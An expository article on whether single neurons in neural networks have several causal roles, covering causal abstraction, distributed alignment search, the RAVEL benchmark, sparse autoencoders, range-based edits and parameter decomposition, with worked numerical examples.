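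A later project used GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of these, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. Few of the neurons therefore have a simple description that GPT-4 could find, but the rest aren't necessarily polysemantic. Some may respond to one complicated thing, or to something people wouldn't recognise.

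*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured how much the most active neurons overlap between classes. For each class in five datasets, the researchers selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if they selected it for more than one class. In IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the selections for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%.

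That figure is less striking than it sounds. If the overlap is the share of one selection that also appears in the other, two random selections of 30% of the neurons would overlap by about 30%. Positive and negative reviews also have a lot in common, so a neuron that responds to actors' names would be highly active for both classes even if it encoded only that feature. The measurement shows that the classes share many of their most active neurons, but not that these neurons encode unrelated features.

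Given these studies, neurons with a single, simple meaning are probably a minority in GPT-2. But all three measured neurons' responses without testing whether the model uses each thing a neuron responds to, so they don't show what proportion of neurons have several causal roles.

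## How does causal abstraction let one unit contribute to several variables?

An explanation of a network's behaviour needs variables such as "the photograph shows a cat", while the network's calculation contains only activations and weights. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Earlier versions did not allow variables to share activations, and one of the paper's main aims is to remove this restriction.

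### Matching a simple model to a detailed one

Suppose a vending machine accepts 10p and 20p coins and releases a drink if it has received at least 50p. A detailed model has variables for the number of 10p coins, the number of 20p coins and whether a drink comes out. A simpler model replaces the two coin counts with the total amount of money.

To compare the two models, we need two maps. One converts states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, so that one 10p coin and two 20p coins become 50p. The other does the same for interventions, so that inserting exactly those coins becomes setting the amount to 50p.

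The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the detailed model, let it run and convert the outcome. In the other, we convert the intervention and run the simple model. Let *L* be the detailed model, *H* the simple one, *τ* the map for states and *ω* the map for interventions. Then for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers:

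*τ*(outcome of *L* under *i*) = outcome of *H* under *ω*(*i*)

Both maps must also reach everything in the simple model, so that none of its interventions lacks a counterpart in the detailed one.

The vending machine passes this test because five 10p coins also add up to 50p and release a drink. Total cholesterol fails it because raising LDL and raising HDL can produce the same total but different risks of heart disease, and no function of the total can give both.

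### Grouping activations

In a constructive abstraction, we divide the detailed variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable in the simple model, and leave out any that we want to ignore. A separate map converts each group's values into a value of its simple variable. The simple model must be an exact transformation of the detailed one for interventions that set whole groups. For example, if a group contains the number of coins of each kind and the simple variable is the total amount of money, setting only the number of 10p coins doesn't count, because it doesn't determine the total.

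*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a small network as an example. The simple model is a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each of which is 0 or 1. It uses a function called XNOR, which is 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

*B*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)

*B*₂ = XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄)

*C* = XNOR(*B*₁, *B*₂)

So *C* is 1 if both pairs of inputs match or if neither does.

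In the network's first layer, unit 1 computes ReLU(*A*₁ − *A*₂) and unit 2 computes ReLU(*A*₂ − *A*₁). Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. The rest of the network outputs 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. We can therefore group units 1 and 2 as *B*₁, which is 1 if their activations are equal, and group units 3 and 4 as *B*₂ in the same way. *C* is 1 if the output is 0.

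We can test one intervention by taking an input on which both pairs match and overwriting units 1 and 2 with the values 1 and 0. The network's output changes from 0 to 0.01, which means that *C* is 0. In the circuit, setting *B*₁ to 0 while *B*₂ is 1 also makes *C* 0.

If we overwrite both units with 2 instead, their activations are equal, so *B*₁ is 1 under the rule. But the output rises to 0.04, as if the pair differed. The map for *B*₁ must therefore exclude pairs of activations that no input produces. Constructive abstraction describes how the network behaves under interventions within its normal range, and an arbitrary number may fall outside it.

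Because the groups don't overlap, each activation contributes to at most one variable in the simple model. Geiger and colleagues show that any such grouping consists of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. None of these can split a variable, which is a problem for the cat-and-car unit A because its activation bears on both *cat* and *car*. We could merge units A and B into one variable with the values "neither", "cat only", "car only" and "both", but then the simple model would no longer have separate variables for cats and cars.

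The restriction applies to activations rather than components, so we can put some of an attention head's outputs in one group and some in another. A single unit has only one activation, so it can go in only one group.

### Changing the variables before grouping them

The bulldozer's track speeds determine its forward speed and turn, and vice versa, so converting one pair into the other loses no information. Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one conversion like this a bijective translation and prove that it always produces an exact transformation.

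Each new variable needs its own function. To find it, we convert the new variables' values back into the old variables, apply the old functions, convert the results into the new variables, and read off the one we want.

Interventions work in a similar way. Suppose the left track's speed is 2 and the right track's is 4, so the forward speed is 3 and the turn is 2. To set the turn to 0, we let the tracks' usual causes produce their speeds, convert these into forward speed and turn, replace the turn with 0 and convert back. Both tracks then have a speed of 3. If their usual causes had produced 1 and 3, the same intervention would have given both tracks a speed of 2.

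Setting the turn therefore replaces the functions for both tracks with new ones that depend on the old, rather than setting either track to a fixed speed. Geiger and colleagues call any operation that takes a model's functions and returns new ones an interventional. An ordinary intervention is a simple case in which the new function is a constant.

Some interventionals are nothing like setting a variable. For example, an operation might swap a variable's values, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. Performing it twice changes nothing, whereas setting a variable to 1 twice leaves it at 1. The theory therefore uses sets of interventionals that form an intervention algebra, which means that they obey the same two rules as ordinary interventions:

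- Operations on different variables give the same result in either order.
- A later operation on a variable replaces an earlier one on the same variable.

Setting the digits of a whole number obeys both rules. If we start with 352 and set the last digit to 7 and the middle digit to 0, we get 307 in either order. If we instead set the last digit to 7 and then to 4, we get 354, just as if we had only set it to 4. Each digit can therefore serve as a variable, even if the original model has just one variable for the whole number.

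To describe a network whose units have overlapping roles, we first translate the activations into new variables and then group them. The groups still don't overlap, but each new variable may depend on many units, and each unit may help determine many new variables. A simple model that fits the network in this way is called an abstraction under translation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of that system.

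### Two circuits with the same output

The same paper illustrates translation with a second circuit. Call the circuit of three XNOR gates *M*, and the second one *M\**. It has the same inputs and output as *M*, but different variables in between:

*D*₁ = XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂)

*D*₂ = XNOR(XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂), XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄))

*C* = *D*₂

*D*₁ is the same as *B*₁, and *D*₂ is already the final answer. Nothing in *M\** is the same as *B*₂, but *D*₁ and *D*₂ together determine it, because *B*₂ = XNOR(*D*₁, *D*₂):

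| *D*₁ | *D*₂ | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping alone can't turn *M\** into *M*. If *D*₂ is 0, *B*₂ may be 0 or 1 depending on *D*₁, so the group for *B*₂ would have to include *D*₁. But the group for *B*₁ would have to include *D*₁ too, and *D*₁ can't be in both. Translation avoids this conflict because each row of the table pairs one combination of *D*₁ and *D*₂ with one combination of *B*₁ and *B*₂. Under this translation, *D*₁ contributes to both *B*₁ and *B*₂.

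We can work out what each intervention on *M* means for *M\** in the same way as for the bulldozer. XOR is the opposite of XNOR, so it is 1 if its inputs differ:

| Intervention on *M* | *D*₁ becomes | *D*₂ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| set *B*₁ to 1 | 1 | XNOR(*A*₃, *A*₄) |
| set *B*₁ to 0 | 0 | XOR(*A*₃, *A*₄) |
| set *B*₂ to 1 | unchanged | XNOR(*A*₁, *A*₂) |
| set *B*₂ to 0 | unchanged | XOR(*A*₁, *A*₂) |

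For example, suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so *C* is 0 in both circuits. If we set *B*₁ to 0 in *M*, *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 0, so *C* becomes 1. In *M\**, *D*₁ becomes 0 and *D*₂ becomes XOR(1, 0) = 1, so *C* also becomes 1.

The table applies only if nobody has already intervened. If *B*₂ has already been set to 1, setting *B*₁ to 0 has to make *D*₂ 0 whatever *A*₃ and *A*₄ are. Using the formula in the table would undo the first intervention, so the operations have to act on the functions currently in place.

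In *M\**, *D*₂ comes directly from the inputs and no other variable depends on *D*₁, so overwriting *D*₁ alone never changes *C*. The translation gives the same result. If *D*₁ changes from 1 to 0 while *D*₂ stays at 1, *B*₁ and *B*₂ both change from 1 to 0. They still match, so *C* is still 1.

A component can have a share in two variables under a translation even if it does nothing in the original system. A probe could read *B*₁ perfectly from *D*₁, but *M\** never uses that information. The paper acknowledges a strong intuition that *M\** doesn't really implement *M*. It suggests treating the operation that sets *B*₁, rather than the state of *D*₁, as the vehicle for *B*₁'s content, since that operation does change the output in the right way. This seems to stretch the idea of a vehicle, because the operation is something a researcher could do to the circuit, not a state the circuit is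 in when it runs normally. It makes sense to check that later parts of the network respond to a unit before saying that it has two causal roles.

### Rotating two units

Later layers do respond to both units in the next example. Suppose a layer encodes two features with strengths *f*₁ and *f*₂ in directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of its two units, which have no ReLU:

*h*₁ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / √2

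*h*₂ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂) / √2

As with the earlier rotation, the next layer can recover the features exactly:

*f*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / √2

*f*₂ = (*h*₂ − *h*₁) / √2

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, called the base, and replaces part of its internal state with the state from another input, called the source. Let the base have only feature 1, with a strength of 2, and let the source have only feature 2, also with a strength of 2:

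| State | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *f*₁ | *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| source | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| base with *h*₁ from the source | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| base with *h*₂ from the source | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| base with *f*₂ from the source | 0 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |

Copying the first unit's activation changes both features, and copying the second unit's changes neither. The two units matter equally, but copying the second has no effect here because its activation happens to be the same on both inputs. A researcher who tried only these two experiments might wrongly conclude that only the first unit matters.

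If the source had a strength of 1 for feature 2 instead, copying the first unit's activation would give *f*₁ = 0.5 and *f*₂ = 1.5. Neither input has either of these values, so it would be hard to say which feature the experiment had changed.

To copy only feature 2, we convert both states into *f*₁ and *f*₂, replace the original *f*₂ with the source's, and convert back. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It changes the first unit's activation from 1.41 to 0 and the second's from 1.41 to 2.83, but leaves *f*₁ at 2. We can therefore set either feature by itself, even though each unit contributes to both.

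Any state in which *h*₁ + *h*₂ is about 2.83 encodes a strength of 2 for feature 1, whatever the individual activations are, so the feature's vehicle is no longer a unit or a group of units. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that a vehicle might be a set of points in the space of a group of neurons' activations, which fits rotated features well.

A translation can also simplify the functions of later variables. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two inputs that are each 0 or 1 go through a 20-degree rotation, which turns the inputs 1 and 0 into about 0.94 and −0.34. A later variable is 1 only if both inputs are 1. For the rotated values *y*₁ and *y*₂, this condition is roughly 1.28 × *y*₁ + 0.60 × *y*₂ = 2, which looks arbitrary. After the translation, the condition is just that the two values add up to 2.

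### Learning the rotation

Researchers don't know the right rotation for a trained network in advance, but they can learn it with distributed alignment search. They write down a simple causal model, choose a layer of the network and decide how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. They start with an arbitrary rotation and use it to perform distributed interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs. The causal model predicts the output after each intervention. Training then adjusts the rotation, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible.

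The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output. This score needs a baseline because some interventions should leave the output unchanged. If a variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the base and the source have the same value half the time, and copying it should change nothing in those cases. A rotation that never affects the output could therefore score 50% if the network performs its task perfectly.

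The 2023 preprint of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues) illustrates the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of shapes and has to answer "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have used versions of it to study abstract reasoning in children and animals, and some researchers doubted that neural networks could learn it in a way that generalises to new objects. The obvious algorithm, the circuit *M*, compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results.

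Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Exactly one pair matches in each, so the correct answer is "false" for both. If we copy the value of the variable for whether the first pair matches from the source to the base, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm predicts "true". This is a good test because the network can't pass it by repeating its answer for either input.

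Geiger and colleagues first built a network by hand, with a separate group of four units for each of the two intermediate variables. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and therefore 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree on the interventions for all of these pairs, for either variable, and also when the two variables take their values from different sources.

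They then considered a network that had learned the task through training. It wasn't clear from the weights whether it used the same algorithm. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the researchers who developed distributed alignment search couldn't find groups of whole units that corresponded to the algorithm's variables. But when they rotated the space of a hidden layer's activations, they found that the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

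This suggests that individual units in the trained network contribute to both comparisons, but it isn't conclusive. Failing to find a suitable grouping doesn't prove that none exists, and a rotation has more freedom than a grouping, so it should fit more easily. The restriction to rotations is important because, with no limits on the translation, nearly any network can be made to fit any algorithm that solves its task.

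A learned rotation may also work only on the kind of input researchers used to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* warns that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful. The risk is sometimes easy to test for. If researchers have found a variable in a language model that compares prices in one currency, they can check whether the same rotation works for another currency.

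Rotations can't always separate two variables, because they keep perpendicular directions perpendicular. Suppose the next layer computes *cat* as unit B's activation minus half of unit A's, and *car* as A's activation minus B's. These two directions aren't perpendicular. On a photograph with only a cat, both activations are 2. If we rotate the axes so that one lines up with the direction for *cat*, then lower that coordinate until *cat* is 0, A's activation becomes 2.4 and B's becomes 1.2. Removing *cat* this way therefore also raises *car* from 0 to 1.2.

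We can solve the problem by using *cat* and *car* themselves as the new variables. Setting *cat* to 0 then changes both activations to 0 and leaves *car* at 0. This translation is still linear and invertible, but it stretches the space as well as rotating it.

### More features than units

Linear translations work less well for features in superposition, because an invertible linear map turns two activations into exactly two variables. We can compute a third weighted sum of the activations, but at least one of the three will then be a weighted sum of the other two. With three features at 120 degrees to each other, for instance, the readings before the ReLU always add up to 0, so setting two of them to 1 forces the third to be −2. Because the three readings can't be set independently, a causal model can't treat them as separate variables.

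One way round this is to restrict the activations to values that occur on real inputs. Suppose three features are each either absent (0) or present (1), and the units compute:

unit 1 = *f*₁ + 0.5 × *f*₃

unit 2 = *f*₂ + 0.25 × *f*₃

The eight combinations of features produce eight different pairs of activations. For example, the activations are 1.5 and 0.25 only when features 1 and 3 are present and feature 2 is absent. If we consider only these eight pairs, we can translate them one-to-one into values of three variables and set each variable separately. To remove feature 3 from this example, we change the activations to 1 and 0.

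This translation is nonlinear because it depends on whether the first activation ends in 0.5. As with the digits of a single number, the translation is relevant to the network's computation only if later layers can make the same distinction.

Some networks encode several variables in one direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. In some of these networks, the direction of the internal state indicates which symbol appeared, and the order of magnitude indicates its position in the sequence. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences share one direction. The paper reports no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear vehicle in a pretrained large language model, although some features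 of such models need more than one dimension.

Another approach is to accept an approximate match. Geiger and colleagues define an approximate transformation by choosing a measure of the distance between two outcomes, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the distances, such as their average. If the three features at 120 degrees are rare and the probabilities reflect this, a model with three separate variables can have a very small average error.

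The average depends heavily on the choice of probabilities, though. Interventions that combine rare features hardly affect it, even if the model's predictions for them are badly wrong. Two roles of a unit are also active at once in these interventions, so anyone who wants to know whether the roles are separable should report the error for these cases on its own.

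## Can one role be changed while the others stay fixed?

Measuring side effects is the hardest part of testing whether two roles can be separated, because a unit may have roles that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers have tried to separate the roles of shared units by looking for directions in a layer's activations, ranges of a single unit's activation, paths into a unit, and patterns in the network's weights.

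### Changing a city's continent but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of an entity inside a language model without changing its other attributes. For example, while the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the part of its internal state that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part from a text about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". If the researcher makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

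The benchmark averages two scores. The cause score is the proportion of swaps that give the target attribute its new value, and the isolation score is the proportion that leave the other attributes unchanged. A method that changes the continent in 80% of tests and leaves the other attributes unchanged in 60% therefore scores 70% overall.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It has 3,552 cities, for example, each with a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. Some tests use entities that were absent from the training data, and others use new wordings. These are the overall scores for Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, at whichever layer gave the best result:

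| What the researchers swap | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state at the entity's last token | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| a learned selection of whole units | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| the same, with training that also rewards isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An edit that did nothing would score about 50%. The tests use questions that the model already answers correctly, so this edit would pass nearly every isolation test and fail nearly every cause test. Even the best scores in the table are therefore modest. Directions still score higher than whole units, as we would expect if most units contribute to several attributes.

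The last two rows also show that the result depends heavily on the search method. Ordinary distributed alignment search rewards a direction only for changing the target. Swapping the direction it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of tests. Adding a reward for leaving other attributes unchanged removed most of these side effects, so the continent and the time zone were more separable in the network than the first search suggested.

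None of the five methods that learned from labelled examples could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Their shared failure is decent evidence that the model encodes these pairs together, but all five searched only for units or directions and would have missed a nonlinear encoding.

The data may be part of the reason it is hard to change one role without changing the others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that we can't test whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless we observe cases where one changes without the other. Similarly, almost every city where people mainly speak Japanese is in Japan, so examples of such cities do little to separate the language from the country.

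It isn't clear what would count as successfully changing a city's country while keeping its continent fixed. No city is in both Japan and Europe, so the two attributes can't be fixed independently as facts about cities. A network's activations might still encode that combination, but if changing Paris's country to Japan also changed its continent to Asia, the model would be making a sensible inference.

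Separability also depends on the layer. For a city's country, the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who tested only layer 8 might wrongly conclude that the model can't separate a city's country from the city's other attributes.

### Finding directions without labels

RAVEL's most successful methods need a list of attributes in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time:

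1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each candidate feature, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. This gives one coefficient per feature.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results.
3. Training adjusts both steps to reduce the difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals, plus a penalty on the total of the coefficients.

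There are usually many more candidate features than units. The autoencoders in the RAVEL experiments had 16,384 features for 4,096 activations.

The penalty explains why this procedure can find features in superposition. With the three features at 120 degrees from each other in a layer of two units, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87 when only feature 2 is present. An autoencoder that has learned feature 2's direction can rebuild them with a single coefficient of 1. An autoencoder whose directions follow the units' axes needs coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the first has the lower penalty.

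To replace feature 2 with feature 1, a researcher sets the second coefficient to 0 and the first to 1, then decodes. The activations become 1 and 0.

The procedure works less well when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no added constant, each coefficient is only 0.5 and the rebuilt activations are 0.25 and 0.43. Later layers would receive half the original signal even without an edit. This is one reason to distrust side effects measured with an inaccurate autoencoder, since some of them come from the rebuilding.

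Sparse autoencoders did poorly on RAVEL, but the ones tested were small and dated from 2024. They were also at a disadvantage because they were trained without labels, so the researchers had to use a separate classifier to choose which features stood for which attribute.

### Making features nearly perpendicular

Interference between feature directions limits what any such method can achieve, but it shrinks as the directions approach a right angle. Adding 1 to one feature changes another feature's reading by 0.5 when their directions are 120 degrees apart, but by only about 0.05 when they are 87 degrees apart.

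*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives a limit on how far an edit's effect on the output can differ from that of a perfectly isolated edit. One part of the limit comes from interference already present. The other part is proportional to the square of the edit's size times the sum of the squared overlaps between the edited feature's direction and those of the other features. For three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, that sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

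Small overlaps also add up. If a feature overlaps with 1,000 others by 0.05 each, its squared overlaps sum to 1,000 × 0.0025 = 2.5, five times the sum in the 120-degree arrangement. The overlaps can't all be zero if there are more features than dimensions. For example, the average squared overlap between three directions in two dimensions is at least 0.25.

Miller and colleagues reduced the overlaps by changing the network. They started with an autoencoder of 65,536 features that keeps only the 20 largest coefficients for each token, and trained it further with a penalty on overlaps. They placed it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, so that all information had to pass through it, then adjusted the language model to work with the new directions. Stronger penalties produced smaller overlaps, and the model's accuracy on school maths problems stayed about the same.

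The researchers swapped names to test whether they could change one role without affecting the others. In one problem, Mike writes letters, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. Whenever the feature for "Mike" became active, the researchers replaced it with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624.

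Miller and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 12 features for first names and 3,960 maths problems, checking whether the answer was right and whether the new name appeared. They report that penalising overlaps made the interventions more isolated.

These measures would reveal damage to the model's arithmetic, but they cover few of the other things an edit could disturb. In the Aquaman example, the wording of the solution changes as well as the name. The researchers had also retrained the network, so the experiment suggests that a network can have more separable features with little loss of accuracy, not that the original network's features were separable.

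Changing how a network learns doesn't necessarily separate the roles of single units. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained image classifiers with a penalty that encourages spatial organisation among units. The resulting clusters were 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random sets of the same size, but individual units were no more monosemantic than before.

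### Separating concepts by range

A different approach keeps the same units but edits one only when its activation falls in a certain range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that a neuron's activations for one concept typically form a bell-shaped distribution, and that different concepts often have different averages. For each neuron and concept, the researchers took the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the average. To erase the concept, they set the neuron to zero only when its activation was inside that range.

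Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 for sports articles and 4 for business articles, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The range for sports runs from 0.75 to 3.25. Setting the neuron to zero only when its activation falls in this range affects about 99% of the sports articles but only about 7% of the business articles. Setting it to zero on every input would affect all the articles.

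The researchers applied both kinds of edit to the most active neurons in the second-to-last layer, using half of them in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The figures show how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target class and on the other classes:

| Model and task | Target, whole neurons | Target, ranges | Others, whole neurons | Others, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
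| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Editing only a range of a neuron's activations erased the target class about as well as editing the whole neuron, and did less damage elsewhere. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity (lower is better) rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range edits and to about 12 with whole-neuron edits.

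In Llama, an edit meant for one news topic still cost the model nearly half its accuracy on the others, so the topics are far from separated. GPT-2 did much better, but its confidence in the correct answer for the other news topics fell more with range edits (22 points) than with whole-neuron edits (16 points). Some of range edits' overall advantage may come simply from editing fewer activations.

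A more basic limit is that one activation can't be in two ranges at once, just as the thermostat's reading can't be both "cold" and "hot". An article about the finances of a football club might give the neuron an activation of 3. An edit aimed at sports would set this to zero and also remove whatever the neuron contributed about business. The classification tests don't cover such cases, because each text has only one correct class. They show that a researcher can often change what a neuron does on one kind of input with little effect on another kind, which is useful but weaker than changing one of two roles that are active together.

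In the same study, range edits also reduced side effects when applied to sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. If each feature encoded only one thing, dividing it into ranges would help less.

### Separating the paths into a unit

A unit may also respond to two things because two different sets of earlier units feed it. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to divide neurons in image classifiers. One neuron responded to both hairy dogs and mazes. For each of the 100 images that activated a neuron most, *PURE* calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the neuron's activation. It then grouped images with similar contributions and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron.

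In a simplified version, the neuron has two inputs, a fur detector with a weight of 2 and a detector for maze-like lines with a weight of 3. On a photograph of a dog, the detectors' activations might be 2 and 0, so their contributions are 4 and 0. On a photograph of a maze, the activations might be 0 and 2, so the contributions are 0 and 6. The two photographs activate the neuron by different paths, and we can see this from the contributions without knowing anything about the images.

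Dreyer and colleagues evaluated the method with CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two images are. Images within each group were more alike, and the groups more different, than when the researchers sorted images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. This test measures similarity within and between groups, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone disabled one path.

In the simplified example, setting the fur detector's weight to zero would stop the neuron from responding to dogs but leave its activation for the maze at 6. Even in a photograph of a dog in a maze, this would remove only the dog's contribution, lowering the activation from 10 to 6. Editing by range can't do this because it acts on the total activation rather than the separate contributions.

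However, dividing a unit's incoming paths separates only the causes of its activation. An activation of 4 has the same effects on later layers whether fur or maze lines caused it. The method is also less informative if the fur detector is itself polysemantic.

### Separating the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes:

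unit 1 = *a* + *b*

unit 2 = *a* − *b*

We can divide these weights into two components. The first reads *a* and adds it to both units. The second reads *b*, adds it to unit 1 and subtracts it from unit 2. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the units' activations are 5 and 1. Removing the second component changes both activations to 3. Both components contribute to each unit, but we have removed the effect of *b* without disabling either unit.

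This division is easy because we chose the numbers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding such components in a trained language model. Each component reads one direction and writes one direction, and the components must add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. Training also favours components that the model needs on as few inputs as possible.

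The central requirement is that removing any combination of components that an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged. Removing them all at once doesn't fully test this, because the effects of two components that both matter may cancel out. During training, the researchers therefore searched for the combinations whose removal would change the output most and adjusted the components to reduce that change.

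They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The result used about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. When the researchers removed random amounts of the others, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27% of its original training. Removals chosen by a 20-step search for damaging combinations changed its predictions moderately, but those chosen by a 160-step search wrecked them. So removing some combinations of the components that the method labels unnecessary on an input still harms the model's predictions.

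The components are spread across attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of the model's second layer. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing other components of the same kind had little effect. One head in that layer mostly attends to the previous token, but it shares this role with other heads and also takes part in other components.

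The researchers edited the output of a component that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face. They wanted the model to finish emoticons with the letter "o", which gives a surprised face, without changing how it handles the colon's many other uses. They measured how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on all text where the component was not supposed to matter.

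For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small additions to the same layer's weights to produce the surprised faces while changing as little else as possible. With only 10 training examples, this caused fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both places. The hand edit shows that understanding a component can be enough to change its role predictably, but it doesn't show that editing by hand is the most selective way to do so. They describe the investigation as very preliminary.

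Some components also seemed to have two unrelated jobs. Such a component did one job when the activations pointed along the direction it reads and the other when they pointed against it. Dividing the weights reduced the sharing of roles but did not eliminate it.

The method may extend to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. They report editable components in Qwen-3-8B, a model with more than 100 times as many parameters.

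### When a swap works by another route

All the methods that swap directions assume that if swapping a direction changes the output as predicted, the network normally uses that direction to produce the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this assumption can be false for distributed alignment search. A direction may combine activity that later layers ignore with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but never varies on real inputs.

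A three-unit network shows how this can happen. Units 1 and 2 both copy the input *x*, which is 1 or −1. Unit 3 is always 0, and the output is unit 1 + 2 × unit 3. The network therefore uses only unit 1. Unit 2 carries the information but does not affect the output, and unit 3 is dormant.

Suppose a researcher swaps the direction that runs equally along units 2 and 3. The base has an *x* of 1 and the source has an *x* of −1:

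| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| source | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| base after the swap | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The swap changes the output from 1 to −1, as it would if the network used the direction to represent *x*, but it leaves unit 1 unchanged. The information about the source comes from unit 2, and the swap carries it into unit 3, which doesn't contribute to the output on any real input. Swapping unit 2 or unit 3 alone would not change the output.

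The swap could also pass a test of isolation, which matters when a unit has two roles. If unit 1 also contributed to another output, the swap would leave that output unchanged. A researcher might then conclude that the two roles are separable, although the experiment never changed unit 1.

However, a direction isn't suspect merely because part of it lies in activity that later layers ignore. In the same network, swapping the direction that runs equally along units 1 and 2 changes both from 1 to −1, the state that the source produces. Unit 2 still has no effect on the output, but unit 1 does, just as it does when the network runs normally.

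It is more useful to identify the part of the direction that changes the output and check whether it varies on real inputs. In the misleading swap, that part is unit 3, and its value of −1 never occurs without the swap. In the second swap, it is unit 1, whose value of −1 is normal.

### States the network never produces

The misleading swap is an extreme case of a common problem, since most interventions put a network into states that no input would produce. Suppose the natural activations of two units all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives the activations 1 and 0, and another gives 0 and 1. Copying the first unit's activation from the first input to the second gives 1 and 1, which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that if researchers try enough such swaps, one must eventually produce a state outside the natural ones, unless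 the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

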